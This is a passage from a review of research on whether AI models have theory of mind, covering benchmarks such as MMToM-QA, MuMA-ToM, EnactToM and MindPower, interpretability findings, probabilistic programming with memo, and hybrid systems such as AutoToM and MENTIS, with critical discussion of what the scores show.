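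High scores on MMToM-QA are also weaker evidence of visual understanding than they might seem. People who got only the text still answered 82.5% of the questions correctly, against 68.9% for those who got only the video. Some of the hybrid systems scored on these tests, such as *AutoToM* (2025), convert everything into text before reasoning. On video alone, GPT-4V scored 46.0%, and a small model from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 38.2%. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) raised the small model's score to 66.3%, nearly the human figure for video alone, by adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran. Some of that gain must have come from removing a consistent error, since 38.2% is well below chance, but the gain also suggests that the model had picked up more from the video than its answers showed.

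### Still pictures, viewpoints and intentions

Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, 2023) gave models some of the pictures that psychologists had used to test the naïve utility calculus. An astronaut crosses different kinds of ground to pick up one of several care packages, and the viewer judges how tiring each kind of ground is and how much the astronaut values each package. A later version of the study added a second task, in which a blue figure pushes or pulls boxes and the viewer judges whether it is helping or hindering a red figure.

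No model's judgements came close to people's. On helping and hindering, one person's ratings correlated with the average person's at 0.93, where 0 means no relationship. The highest correlation for any model was 0.19, and Claude 3 Opus (2024) scored −0.25, so it tended slightly towards the wrong answer. With the astronaut, Claude 3 Opus did best at judging rewards, at 0.39, and all the models were weak on costs.

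I would not read much about minds into these numbers, one is tempted to say, and the researchers' own control questions support that caution.

Most of the models struggled to count the care packages, and even the commercial ones couldn't reliably count the boxes, though there were never more than three. A model that can't find the boxes is unlikely to judge correctly what the blue figure is doing with them. Each picture also showed a sequence of movements in a single frame.

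In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested 230 models released up to spring 2025 on CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions covering twelve basic abilities. Two of these abilities concern other people: *perspective-taking*, which is working out what others see, and *intentionality*, which is working out what they want. People scored 92% on perspective-taking, while GPT-4o scored 43% and OpenAI's o1 (2024) scored 55%. On intentionality, people scored 82%, GPT-4o 85% and o1 88%. Larger models were slightly worse at perspective-taking than smaller ones.

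Li and colleagues conclude that models do well on abilities that children develop late and badly on those they develop early. For reasoning about people, this conclusion depends on classifying the understanding of intentions as a late ability, which is hard to reconcile with Woodward's results on infants. Some of the scores are also strange. Six of the models in their main comparison scored above 60% on perspective-taking, and all six scored below 35% on intentionality. A real difference in ability is hard to see as the explanation, so the way those models answered or the way the researchers scored them may be partly responsible.

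Their other experiment gives better evidence of whether models use shortcuts. They took 45 questions from across the test and changed each picture so that the same question had the opposite answer. A model that understands the scene should get both versions right. Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the original pictures but worse than chance on the altered ones. These models seem to have based their answers on what such pictures usually show, much as GPT-3.5 did with the bag of popcorn.

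### Where the errors come from

A model may be wrong about Ines because it failed to detect an event, lost track of who saw the event, or reasoned badly from a correct record. An overall score doesn't distinguish these errors, and it can hide the first kind. If a model misses Paul moving the cup out of the cupboard, it will still correctly predict that Ines goes to the cupboard. A good test therefore includes questions about both where the cup is and where Ines thinks it is.

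Models often misperceived the videos, but this was not the main reason GPT-4o scored poorly on MuMA-ToM. Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) described people's actions correctly only 54.4% of the time. It often made mistakes because an object was small or a hand covered it. But when they gave GPT-4o a list of the true actions, it scored 53.2%, barely above the 50.6% it scored with the original material.

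Liao and colleagues tested only the question of who saw what, using fifty groups of four short written event records and no images. In each group, a person sees an object in one place, and the object then moves to one of two new places, either in the person's view or out of it. GPT-4o always located the object correctly, but it was right about the person's belief only 57% of the time, and it got all four beliefs right in 6% of the groups. This is close to the practical test that suits every account of theory of mind, because only the person's belief should change the answer.

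They then built a system around GPT-4o that stores a separate record for each person. With these records, it correctly identified 99% of beliefs when the person hadn't seen the object move. Without them, it identified 22%, and all 78 of its errors gave the object's true location. GPT-4o lacked a way here to keep its own knowledge separate from what it thought another person believed, which is also the hard part for people when they simulate someone else's mind.

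Yi and colleagues separated the stages in another way. GPT-4o answered 61.4% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly when it read the written version of each scene, and 77.4% when it first translated the scene into a list of events in a formal language. When a conventional program then worked through the list and kept a checked record of the state of the world after each event, accuracy rose to 88.3%. On MuMA-ToM, the three scores were 41.8%, 79.6% and 88.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the MMToM-QA goal questions also rose, from 51.5% to 89.0%.

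Yi and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that models fail these tests mainly because of poor record-keeping, not poor reasoning about beliefs. Their program records which objects each person has seen and what each person has heard, and working that out is a large part of attributing a belief. Their result is also hard to reconcile with the finding that a list of true actions hardly helped GPT-4o, unless the formal language, with its explicit rules about seeing and hearing, accounts for much of their result.

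Some errors remained even with a correct record. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of them and attributed 27 to reasoning. In one, the record correctly stated that Karen opened the microwave, saw a bag of chips and left it there, but GPT-4o still answered that she was looking for chips. GPT-4V had made the same kind of mistake two years earlier, and Liao and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) got only 1.3% of such questions right. If Ines opened the cupboard, saw the biscuits and shut the door, a robot that made this mistake would bring her the biscuits.

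### What happens inside the models

A model's answers alone can't establish whether it represents beliefs, because enough shortcuts could produce the same answers. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine its internal activity and change it to see the effect. Steele and colleagues review earlier work which found that a character's belief can be identified from a model's internal activity, and that altering this activity changes the model's answers. Two studies from 2026 extend this work, but their findings point to different conclusions.

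Steele and colleagues tested models with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Each example mentioned two colours, in varying order, so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the only colour or the latest one. Models with about three billion parameters failed the test or were unreliable, but those with seven billion passed. The researchers then ran a model on two versions of a sentence, copied a small part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed.

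They found two separate mechanisms. One holds the colour, and works the same way whether the question is about Anna's belief or the cup. The other acts like a switch at the question, selecting either Anna's belief or reality. Flipping the switch made the model give the other answer for that sentence, without bringing in a colour from elsewhere. Three families of models had the same arrangement. When the model had to infer a belief from what a character saw, changing what the character saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. There is no reason to expect this from a model that had only memorised false-belief stories, and it is probably the best evidence so far that correct answers can rest on something like a representation of belief.

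Sahin and colleagues studied a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B (2024), and asked whether its mechanism was specific to minds. They examined its 1,920 *attention heads*, components that each carry information from earlier words to later ones. Heads in the middle layers responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world, and heads in later layers then retrieved either the old location or the new one. But the same middle heads also responded to an out-of-date photograph and to computer code. In the programming language Python, a programmer can make a copy of a list, which keeps its old contents when the original changes, or give the original a second name, which refers to the changed list. The model distinguished these two cases with largely the same heads it used for true and false beliefs.

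The researchers confirmed this by taking the pattern of activity that marked an outdated photograph and adding it to the model's activity while it answered questions about beliefs. This pattern pushed the answers towards the outdated location slightly more strongly than the belief pattern did. The belief pattern transferred less well to questions about code, where it had only 36% of the code pattern's effect, so the model may use some mechanisms specific to each.

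This finding gives sceptics their strongest argument, which is that the model can pass a false-belief test by using a general mechanism that detects outdated records and isn't specific to minds. Adults seem to treat beliefs differently from other records, since a region towards the back of the right side of the brain responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Defenders can answer that code has no characters or baskets in it, so the finding is strong evidence against memorised stories as the explanation. They can also argue that the theory account requires a mechanism that works for any character and any content, and point out that three-year-olds fail the photograph task as well as the Sally-Anne test.

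Both sides have a point, but a belief, unlike a photograph, can combine with a desire to produce an action. Ines crosses the kitchen because she wants the cup and has an outdated belief about where it is. Steele and colleagues state that their sentences don't test whether a model can predict action from belief, and Sahin and colleagues asked only what the belief, the photograph or the list contained. So neither study tested the step from belief and desire to action, and on MMToM-QA, GPT-5.4 still does no better than guessing at roughly this step. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these interventions on GPT-5.4, because its weights are not public.

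## Can a machine build its own model of a new social situation?

An inverse-planning model built for food trucks doesn't work for a card game. Suppose Ines leaves the kitchen and sits down to play cards with Paul and a neighbour. The relevant facts are now who has seen which cards, what each player is trying to win, and what Paul thinks Ines is holding, rather than walls and footsteps. People make this switch without noticing. For a machine to make it, someone or something has to choose which people to include, what each of them might want or believe, which actions are open to them, and how many levels of belief about belief to allow. In the inverse-planning models described so far, researchers made nearly all of these choices by hand.

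The food-truck model is hard to reuse. As Chandra and colleagues point out, its source code mixes the steps for updating beliefs with those for measuring the distance between parking spots and keeping the student from walking through brick walls, so nobody could simply extract the part about minds and apply it to a card game. A single fixed network of variables doesn't solve the problem either, because adding a third player requires variables that the network doesn't have.

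### A language with words for minds

Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory of mind is a specialised programming language. If so, only the program has to change when Ines sits down to play. Their example of such a language is memo, which began as a tool for cognitive scientists. In memo, "chooses" makes an agent pick from a list of options, "wants" gives the agent a goal, and "knows" gives it access to a fact. "Thinks" sets up a separate model of the world that belongs to one agent and may be wrong, and "observes" updates that model.

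Take the program for Zoe, who wants to meet Ali at a bar but doesn't know which one he will choose. Its first part describes Ali, who likes good bars and dislikes walking:

probability of a bar ∝ exp(quality − distance)

This is the noisy-choice rule with a β of 1. If quality minus distance is 2 for Tony's Tavern and 1 for the only other bar, Ali goes to the Tavern 73% of the time. The program puts this description of Ali inside a "thinks" statement for Zoe, which makes it her belief about him. In the last line, Zoe chooses a bar and gets a reward of 10 if Ali is there and 0 if he isn't. She expects a reward of 7.3 from the Tavern and 2.7 from the other bar, so she picks the Tavern 99% of the time and meets Ali 73% of the time.

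The faulty version that memo rejects leaves out the step in which Zoe averages over the places Ali might be. With these numbers, it would give a 99.995% chance of a meeting. Chandra and colleagues argue that the theory of mind lies in memo's restrictions. A general-purpose language can express every model that memo can, but it also allows models in which Zoe can read minds.

A few more lines in the same language can give Ali a job that Zoe doesn't know about. If she finds him at the Tavern, she can infer that he probably works nearby and use that to decide where to look tomorrow.

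Knowledge about bars, distances and walls comes from outside memo. Chandra and colleagues show this with the infant experiment in which an agent jumps over a hidden stretch of ground. They connect memo to JAX2d, a physics program that simulates a round body pushed with a given strength and angle, with or without a wall in its way. The memo program describes an observer who thinks a wall is as likely to be there as not, and who assumes that the agent knows whether it is. The agent gains 1 for reaching its goal and loses more for a stronger push. JAX2d computes where each push would take the agent, and memo uses the results to infer how likely the wall is. If the agent jumps, the observer concludes that a wall is more likely, because jumping over nothing would waste effort.

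Memo and JAX2d were written by separate teams that had no contact with each other. Together, they reproduce the finding that infants expect an agent to prefer the target for which it jumped a higher barrier. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that older models can make such predictions too, but those models typically run to thousands of lines of code that mix the physics with the psychology. When the two are separate, an engineer could replace the jumping ball with a kitchen without changing the psychology.

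### A smaller language for a younger child

To describe a three-year-old's theory of mind, Chandra and colleagues remove "thinks" and "observes" from memo and call the result memo-junior. They test both languages on a task in which a child finds a pencil in a sweet box and then predicts what a friend outside the room will expect to be in it. A memo program can give the friend a separate model in which the box contains sweets, so it predicts that the friend will say sweets. The closest program in memo-junior uses "knows" to describe the friend's view of the contents, so it predicts that the friend will say a pencil, the same mistake three-year-olds make. A robot limited to memo-junior would likewise send Ines to the dishwasher.

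The smaller language can still represent someone with different tastes. In one experiment, an adult showed disgust at crackers and delight at raw broccoli, and young children who preferred crackers gave the adult broccoli. A memo-junior program can represent the adult's preference with "wants", which uses possible future outcomes and doesn't need a second model of the present. This may explain why children understand desires before beliefs, even though both can describe a world that isn't the actual one.

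Chandra and colleagues also note that "knows" is simpler and faster to run than "thinks", and appears 87 times in 24 published memo models, against 43 for "thinks". They consider this consistent with evidence that people understand knowledge before belief. But the count reflects what adult programmers find convenient, so it is weak support for a claim about children. Chandra and colleagues also assume that three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks because they can't represent false beliefs. Three-year-olds fail the task about the out-of-date photograph too, and lacking a word for other people's thoughts doesn't explain that, because a photograph has no thoughts.

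### Getting a language model to write the program

A person still has to write each memo program, unless a language model can do it. Chandra and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4 (2026) the memo manual and a short instruction to choose the programming language each problem needed and write the code. In one problem, Travis, who lives in San Diego, looks up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends and then buys a plane ticket. The task is to work out whether he thinks she studies at Irvine.

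DeepSeek v4 listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, and gave each combination a value. Flying to Berkeley got 5, and flying to Irvine, which is a short drive away, got −2. DeepSeek then wrote a memo program, which used these values to infer the campus from the ticket. If β is 1, the probability of Irvine falls from one in nine to about 0.06%.

Asked whether Dartmouth or Yale is the quicker drive from Boston, DeepSeek v4 wrote ordinary Python code, because the question doesn't involve anyone's mind. The program printed in the paper would crash, since it stores the driving times under one pair of variable names and compares them under another, perhaps because of a copying error.

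These are demonstrations, with no score over a large set of problems. The choice of words also limits what a program can represent. In the Travis program, Travis "knows" where Rachel studies, which is sensible because he looked it up, but if the website was out of date, the program couldn't represent his mistake. The language rules out incoherent programs but can't ensure that a coherent one describes the right situation.

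### Language models as judges of likelihood

Other methods keep the structure of inverse planning but use a language model for the parts that are hardest to write by hand. The most laborious part is usually the likelihood, which is the probability of an action given a person's desires and beliefs. To calculate it, a planner needs a map and a list of how much effort each action takes. A language model can estimate directly how likely someone is to open the fridge if they want wine and think there is some inside.

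BIP-ALM, which Jin and colleagues introduced with the MMToM-QA test in 2024, first converts the video and text into one symbolic record of the scene and the person's actions. A language model then estimates how likely those actions are under each possible answer, and BIP-ALM combines the estimates using Bayes' rule. According to Shi and colleagues, BIP-ALM handles only one person at a time and needs a language model with extra training on hand-designed symbols.

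Shi and colleagues' own method, LIMP, handles two people and describes everything in ordinary language, so it can use any pretrained language model. It has three stages:

1. It combines what the video shows with what the text says.
2. It turns each possible answer into a hypothesis about three things: what a person believes about the world, whether they mean to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants.
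3. It estimates how likely the person's actions and words would be under each hypothesis.

In one example, John asks where the beer is, Mary sends him to the coffee table, and he finds it there. The question is where Mary was *least* likely to have thought the beer was, supposing she was trying to hinder him. The answer is the coffee table, because someone trying to hinder John would be unlikely to send him where she thought the beer was. To reach this answer, LIMP has to represent what Mary believes about John's goal as well as what she believes about the room. This is second-level reasoning about minds, and LIMP goes no deeper.

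In both methods, the researchers still decide which variables matter. *AutoToM* (2025) automates that decision too. A language model extracts the events and puts them in order, then proposes the smallest model that might answer the question, using only the last event at first. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, discards the implausible ones, and estimates the probabilities that connect the rest. AutoToM then calculates the answer with ordinary Bayesian arithmetic. If the answer is too uncertain, it tries adding another variable, and if that doesn't help enough, it adds an earlier event.

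One of its test stories is about Kavya, a florist who sees some fresh roses. A monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. Does she believe they are fresh? AutoToM's first model includes the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believes, and it gives each answer 50%. The program rates a model by

utility = −uncertainty − cost,

where uncertainty is the entropy of the answer, which is 0.693 for an even split between two options. The two hidden variables cost 0.04 together, so the utility is −0.733, just below the required −0.693. AutoToM therefore adds Kavya's goal and her action. She wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses, which makes sense if she believes they are fresh.

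This rule rewards a model for being certain, whether or not it is right. By the same arithmetic, a model with three hidden variables would pass as soon as it assigned one of two answers a probability of about 67%, even if it had left out something crucial. *AutoToM* lists failures to recognise a relevant variable among its limitations, along with irrelevant hypotheses and poor probability estimates when several hypotheses are similar. The method can build a new model for the card game, but the only variables it can add are goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other agents.

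The table compares GPT-4o (2024) alone, AutoToM using GPT-4o, and a version whose model the researchers specified by hand. ToMi and BigToM are sets of short written stories.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | AutoToM with a hand-specified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 75.5% | 79.8% |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
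| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Average | 63.4% | 80.9% | 82.7% |

Choosing the model automatically lowered scores by less than two points on average, which is the most encouraging result here. Specialised methods did less well outside the tasks they were designed for. BIP-ALM scored 76.7% on MMToM-QA. On MuMA-ToM, where guessing gets 33%, it scored 33.9%, compared with 76.6% for LIMP.

Including every event made AutoToM less accurate and increased the computation it needed, presumably because irrelevant events interfered with its inferences. Keeping the implausible hypotheses used 53% more text without improving accuracy. A later version of AutoToM averaged 82.4% over the five tests, compared with 73.9% for o3-mini (2025), a model trained to reason at length before answering.

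### Adding minds to models of the world

In AI, a *world model* is a system that predicts how a scene will change, often as the result of an action. Most world models cover objects and space. Liu and colleagues observe in the ZTE review that looking at something changes nothing in such a model, because only physical actions affect what happens next. But what people see affects what they do. If Ines sees Paul move her cup, she will walk to a different place than if she hadn't seen him move it.

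Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, add people's minds to the state of the world:

state = (physical state, mental state)

The physical state includes objects, people, their positions, and conditions such as light and noise. The mental state includes each person's beliefs, attention, goals, intentions, emotions, norms and relationships. Actions also have a physical and a mental side. Handing someone a cup moves the cup, and it may also be an apology. The outcome depends on both states, so the same movement can have different consequences for people who interpret it differently.

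The MENTIS system applies this framework using existing language models, without further training. It records the scene in a fixed format and works out what one person can see, hear and infer. It then splits each possible action into its physical and mental sides and predicts what would follow. Finally, it scores each outcome for whether the person would choose it, whether it is physically possible and whether it is socially appropriate, and uses a simple rule to pick the best. In one scene, Alice wants to secretly stop Bob from finding a folder, and the chosen action is to send him to look elsewhere.

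MENTIS always uses the same long list of variables, so it doesn't have to choose them as AutoToM does. This makes it less likely to omit something, but it may do unnecessary work modeling a person's mood and manners when their next step depends only on where a cup is. Fei and Zhao themselves advise using a simpler model when hidden mental states wouldn't change the decision.

Later papers have taken up the idea. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that follows one person through a series of events and carries earlier mental states forward, which the paper calls mental inertia. *MindWorldBench* (2026) tests systems that turn a picture into a video by checking whether the characters act on what they have noticed and believe. A video in which Ines walks straight to the dishwasher would fail, even if it looked perfectly realistic.

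### Do stronger models make the structure unnecessary?

Sceptics can argue, with good evidence from AutoToM's scores, that this added structure only makes up for weak language models. In tests by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 (2026) without the structure nearly matched AutoToM on MMToM-QA and beat it on MuMA-ToM and, by almost fifteen points, on Hi-ToM. The comparison is probably fair, because both papers report the same unaided scores for GPT-4o. Nearly two years of progress in language models raised scores about as much as the structure did, or more.

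But this compares a new model with an old one that has structure built around it. Fei and Zhao gave each of eight models the same questions with and without structure. They made 448 scenes in text, pictures or video, each with six possible next actions for one person. People scored 98.5. The scores below are F1 scores, which here are close to the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Claude Fable 5 (2026) | GPT-4.1 (2025) |
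|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the six options | 31.3 | 33.2 | 32.9 | 29.7 |
| Answers directly | 63.3 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 56.9 |
| Reasons before answering | 74.6 | 79.2 | 77.4 | 68.0 |
| Reasons six times and takes a vote | 77.9 | 83.6 | 80.7 | 73.2 |
| Writes free notes on the scene first | 80.3 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| Fills in a structured record first | 82.6 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 77.0 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 84.9 |
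| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 68.6 |

All eight models did best with the full system. GPT-4.1 with MENTIS did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning six times without it, so the structure made up for more than a year of model progress. This result would be hard to explain if strong models already did everything the structure does.

Fei and Zhao emphasise MENTIS's gain over direct answers, which is 21.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of that gain comes from letting the model reason at all. Compared with taking a vote over six attempts, MENTIS gains 7.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 11.7 for GPT-4.1. Extra computation could explain part of these gains too, because MENTIS makes about twenty requests to the language model for each question if every step is a separate request.

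The strongest model gained the least, as the sceptics would expect. Fei and Zhao conclude that strong models still benefit from explicit structure. That is true of the models they tested, but their results give no reason to think the benefit will last.

They also report that structure helps most in scenes between people, where GPT-5.6 Sol gained 26.4 points over answering directly, compared with 14.0 in scenes about objects. Compared with taking a vote over six attempts, however, the gains are 7.7 and 5.8 points, with the other two kinds of scene in between. So most of the apparent advantage for social scenes comes from reasoning, which a model can do without a special format for minds.

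Removing mental states from MENTIS lowered its score by 12.1 points on average, and removing physical states lowered it by 16.5. These drops show that the later steps use both kinds of record. They don't show that an unaided model fails to use information about people's minds, because an unaided model still has the whole story, while the reduced MENTIS works from an incomplete record. Fei and Zhao also wrote the test themselves and annotated it in the same format that MENTIS uses, so the system may have less of an advantage on tests written by others.

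The case for structure is stronger where a model has a specific, known weakness, as with the goal questions in MMToM-QA. Yi and colleagues built an event-tracking program that removed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's difficulty with those questions. GPT-5.4 still had the same difficulty without such help.

Explicit records also make errors easier to find. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Fei and Zhao replaced the output of one step at a time with the human annotators' version. Correcting only the records of the scene raised the score from 90.7 to 93.5, while correcting only the predictions of what would follow each action raised it to 94.2. Correcting all four intermediate steps raised it to 97.0. The largest single source of error was therefore predicting how the people and the scene would change after someone acted. A robot depends on this same step when it decides whether to hand Ines her cup.

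## Do AI agents act on what others know?

A robot could work out that Ines believes her cup is in the cupboard and still not tell her that it is in the dishwasher. *Literal theory of mind* means answering questions about another's mental states correctly. *Functional theory of mind* means acting well in response to those states without being prompted by a question. Most theory-of-mind tests for language models, including MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, measure the literal kind.

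Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, introduced the two terms and argued that theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they leave out the functional kind. Psychologists can test people with questions because people who correctly predict what someone will do normally use that prediction in their own decisions. Riemer and colleagues see no reason to assume this of language models, which can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached their decisions.

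### Predicting rock without playing paper

The main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move in all 100 rounds. Llama 2 70B (2023) predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time, but its own moves did little better than random ones. A model that correctly predicts "rock" and then plays scissors, which loses to rock, has failed to use its prediction.

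Riemer and colleagues score literal theory of mind by how far the predictions differ from what the partner does. They score the functional kind by *regret*, the reward a player loses by not making the best reply:

regret = sum over all rounds of (reward for the best reply − reward received)

A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and regret is the gap between the best possible score and the actual one. Random play averages 0 a round when 1 was possible, so its regret is 1 a round. Llama 2 70B's regret was 0.97, but it would have been 0.05 if the model had always played the winning reply to its own prediction. A simple program that learned from its wins and losses had a regret of 0.08. Random play is a good defence against a clever opponent, but it makes no use of what the model had learned about this one.

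The failure may have little to do with understanding the opponent. In another experiment, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B (2024) what the opponent was about to do, so it had nothing to infer. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the simple program. Stressing that it should maximise its reward lowered its regret to 0.15, and also removing the payoff table lowered it to 0.10. The model apparently had trouble using a long set of instructions and past results, which is a problem of memory and decision-making.

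A model can also play well while predicting its opponent's moves poorly. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a model trained to reason before answering, had a regret of only 0.07 against opponents that never changed their move, although it predicted those moves correctly just 64% of the time. Against opponents that responded to its own moves, its regret rose to 0.91. All these models are old by now, and their scores are useful mainly because they show that a model can have either ability without the other.

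Literal theory of mind might be enough for people who want only insight from a machine and will make the decisions themselves. Riemer and colleagues accept this for some uses, but reply that even an adviser is more useful if it can recommend an action. The simple program's strong performance is a harder problem for their position. The program has no notion of an opponent's mind, and their definition requires only good adaptation to a partner. So a high functional score is no better evidence than a high literal score that a machine attributes beliefs to others, unless the right action depends on what the partner believes.

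Written stories can meet that condition. *SimpleToM* (2024) uses everyday stories and reports a "jarring gap" between models' ability to state what a person knows and their ability to use that information to predict or judge what the person does. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap.

### Homes where nobody knows everything

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests for the gap in a simulated home. Its 300 tasks mostly involve three AI agents that have to put objects in the right places or open and close furniture. Each agent has some private information, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages, often only to particular partners.

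The tasks differ in how deeply knowledge is nested. At depth 1, Ines has to know that the cup is in the dishwasher. At depth 2, the robot has to know that she knows. At depth 3, Paul has to know that the robot knows that Ines knows, which logicians write as

K_Paul(K_robot(K_Ines(the cup is in the dishwasher))).

The benchmark has 112 tasks at depth 1, 79 at depth 2 and 109 at depth 3. An attempt succeeds if the objects end up as required. Each agent then answers questions about what its partners know, so Juneja and colleagues get both a functional and a literal score from the same attempt.

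They also ran every candidate task with all private information shared with every agent, and rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this step, 51% of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information. Trouble finding or carrying objects is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

In one task, three agents had to put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet, and each could send one message. Only one agent knew which cabinet to use, and it was not allowed in the kitchen. It spent fifteen turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, a second agent guessed the wrong cabinet and told the third to put the frame there, which it did. The first agent then sent the correct cabinet number, too late for anyone to use it.

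Half of the benchmark is "standard" and half is "hard". The table gives average scores for the four models with complete runs.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
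| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that none of the seven models they tested completed any hard task in all three attempts, although the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. They conclude that models can often state what their partners know but cannot reliably use that knowledge.

Results on the hard half fit that conclusion much better than results on the standard half. On standard tasks, both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering belief questions, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. How Juneja and colleagues made the tasks probably explains part of the difference. An AI agent wrote new tasks after studying examples, and models had failed 80% of the examples for the standard half and 90% of those for the hard half. This selects for tasks that are hard to complete, but not for belief questions that are hard to answer. The zeros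 also add little information beyond the averages, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time would succeed three times in a row only once in 8,000 tries. The percentages are based on about 40 scored tasks in each half, and no people took the test for comparison.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven, as with the cabinet, an agent passed on a crucial fact too late. In four, agents wasted scarce messages. In others, agents asked partners to act in rooms they couldn't enter. In eight, an agent did its part but never told the partner who needed to know. For example, one agent opened a fridge and later messaged everyone without mentioning it. That omission is a doubtful explanation for a failed task, because success depends only on the state of the objects, and the fridge was open.

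Not all of these are clearly failures of theory of mind. The agent with the cabinet number may have known that its partners lacked it, but planned badly. Another agent tried twice to message a partner it couldn't reach, although the error from the first attempt had named the only partner it could reach. It failed to use information it already had. But working out whom to tell was part of the difficulty. When Juneja and colleagues included advice on how to coordinate in the private information, average success rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

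### Bringing Alice the apple

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the model in the role of a household robot watching people in simulated homes. In 390 of the 590 scenes the robot should correct a false belief, and in the other 200 it should help with an unstated goal. In one scene, Alice leaves an apple on the table, David puts it in the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. The model has to describe what happened, give Alice's beliefs and the robot's own, and list the robot's actions, such as walking to the fridge, opening it, taking out the apple and walking to Alice. In another scene, a fire hydrant blocks a man in a wheelchair, and the robot should move the hydrant.

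Nine trained people did the same task. Zhang and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer. They scored beliefs and decisions by how similar their meaning was to the reference, and actions by the share of the reference actions that appeared in the answer. All scores are out of 100.

| | Beliefs | Decision | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8 | 56.7 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 39.5 | 34.4 | 2.9 |
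| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 36.8 | 33.9 | 2.5 |
| Small model trained on these scenes | 46.5 | 47.1 | 15.4 |

People were far ahead but matched only about a quarter of the reference actions. Someone who calls out "It's in the fridge" helps Alice just as well as someone who fetches the apple, but gets no credit. The small model had an advantage because it had learned from 80% of the scenes, with reference answers in the same style. When GPT-4o judged whether each answer was coherent and helpful from the robot's point of view, people scored 8.2 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.6. The true gap between people and models is therefore hard to estimate from these scores.

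Many of the errors began with perception. Models described clothes and furniture but missed who had moved what. They then guessed people's goals from the type of room, concluding, for example, that someone searching a kitchen for a missing object wanted to wash up. Open models did much better when the people in the scene talked, sometimes better than the human participants, presumably because the dialogue contained information the models had missed in the video. Structured reasoning also helped. GPT-4o's action score was 0.8 when it answered directly and 0.9 when it reasoned freely, but 2.9 when it had to work through beliefs, desires and intentions in order.

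The false-belief scenes have a further weakness as a test of theory of mind. A robot that assumes everyone knows where everything is could still see that Alice wants the apple and bring it to her. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misinterpret the start of a scene and still act correctly if it knows where the object ended up. Scenes are more demanding when the camera doesn't show where the object went. The robot can then only warn the returning person that the object has moved, and it has no reason to do so unless it has noticed that the person doesn't know.

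### Guiding someone with movement and gaze

Ines may also learn something from where a robot goes and what it looks at. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested this with two AI agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains money. One agent, the guide, knows which box it is, and the other, the seeker, doesn't. Over ten rounds the agents move, turn and change their facial expressions, and in three of the rounds the seeker asks a question and the guide answers. At the end, whichever box the seeker has come closer to opens.

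The guide's goal is sometimes to help the seeker and sometimes to compete for the money. Its instructions either tell it to consider the seeker's beliefs or don't mention them. A competing guide that ignores those beliefs should head for the money and reveal where it is, while one that considers them should lead the seeker to the empty box.

Yan and colleagues ran 200 trials with each of eleven multimodal models, and none behaved as expected throughout. Some failed to produce a useful signal, and others failed to respond to one. Three hardly moved the agents. Several kept choosing the same box whatever the guide did. MiniCPM-8B often made facial expressions, but they carried little information about the boxes. When helping, the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL moved and looked clearly towards the right box, but the seeker's choices were almost unrelated to these signals.

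Yan and colleagues tested two models further by replacing the images with blank ones. This made little difference to the outcomes, and one model gave clearer signals without images. Both models were evidently making poor use of the images, so their failures are weak evidence about whether they could reason from a belief to an action.

A system with a hand-designed module for representing beliefs did well in every condition. Yan and colleagues suggest that explicitly linking beliefs to actions may be enough for this kind of task. But the comparison is uneven because the system's designers had built in that structure. All the multimodal models were open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the results don't apply to leading models. The game was also not tested on people.

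### Making someone believe something

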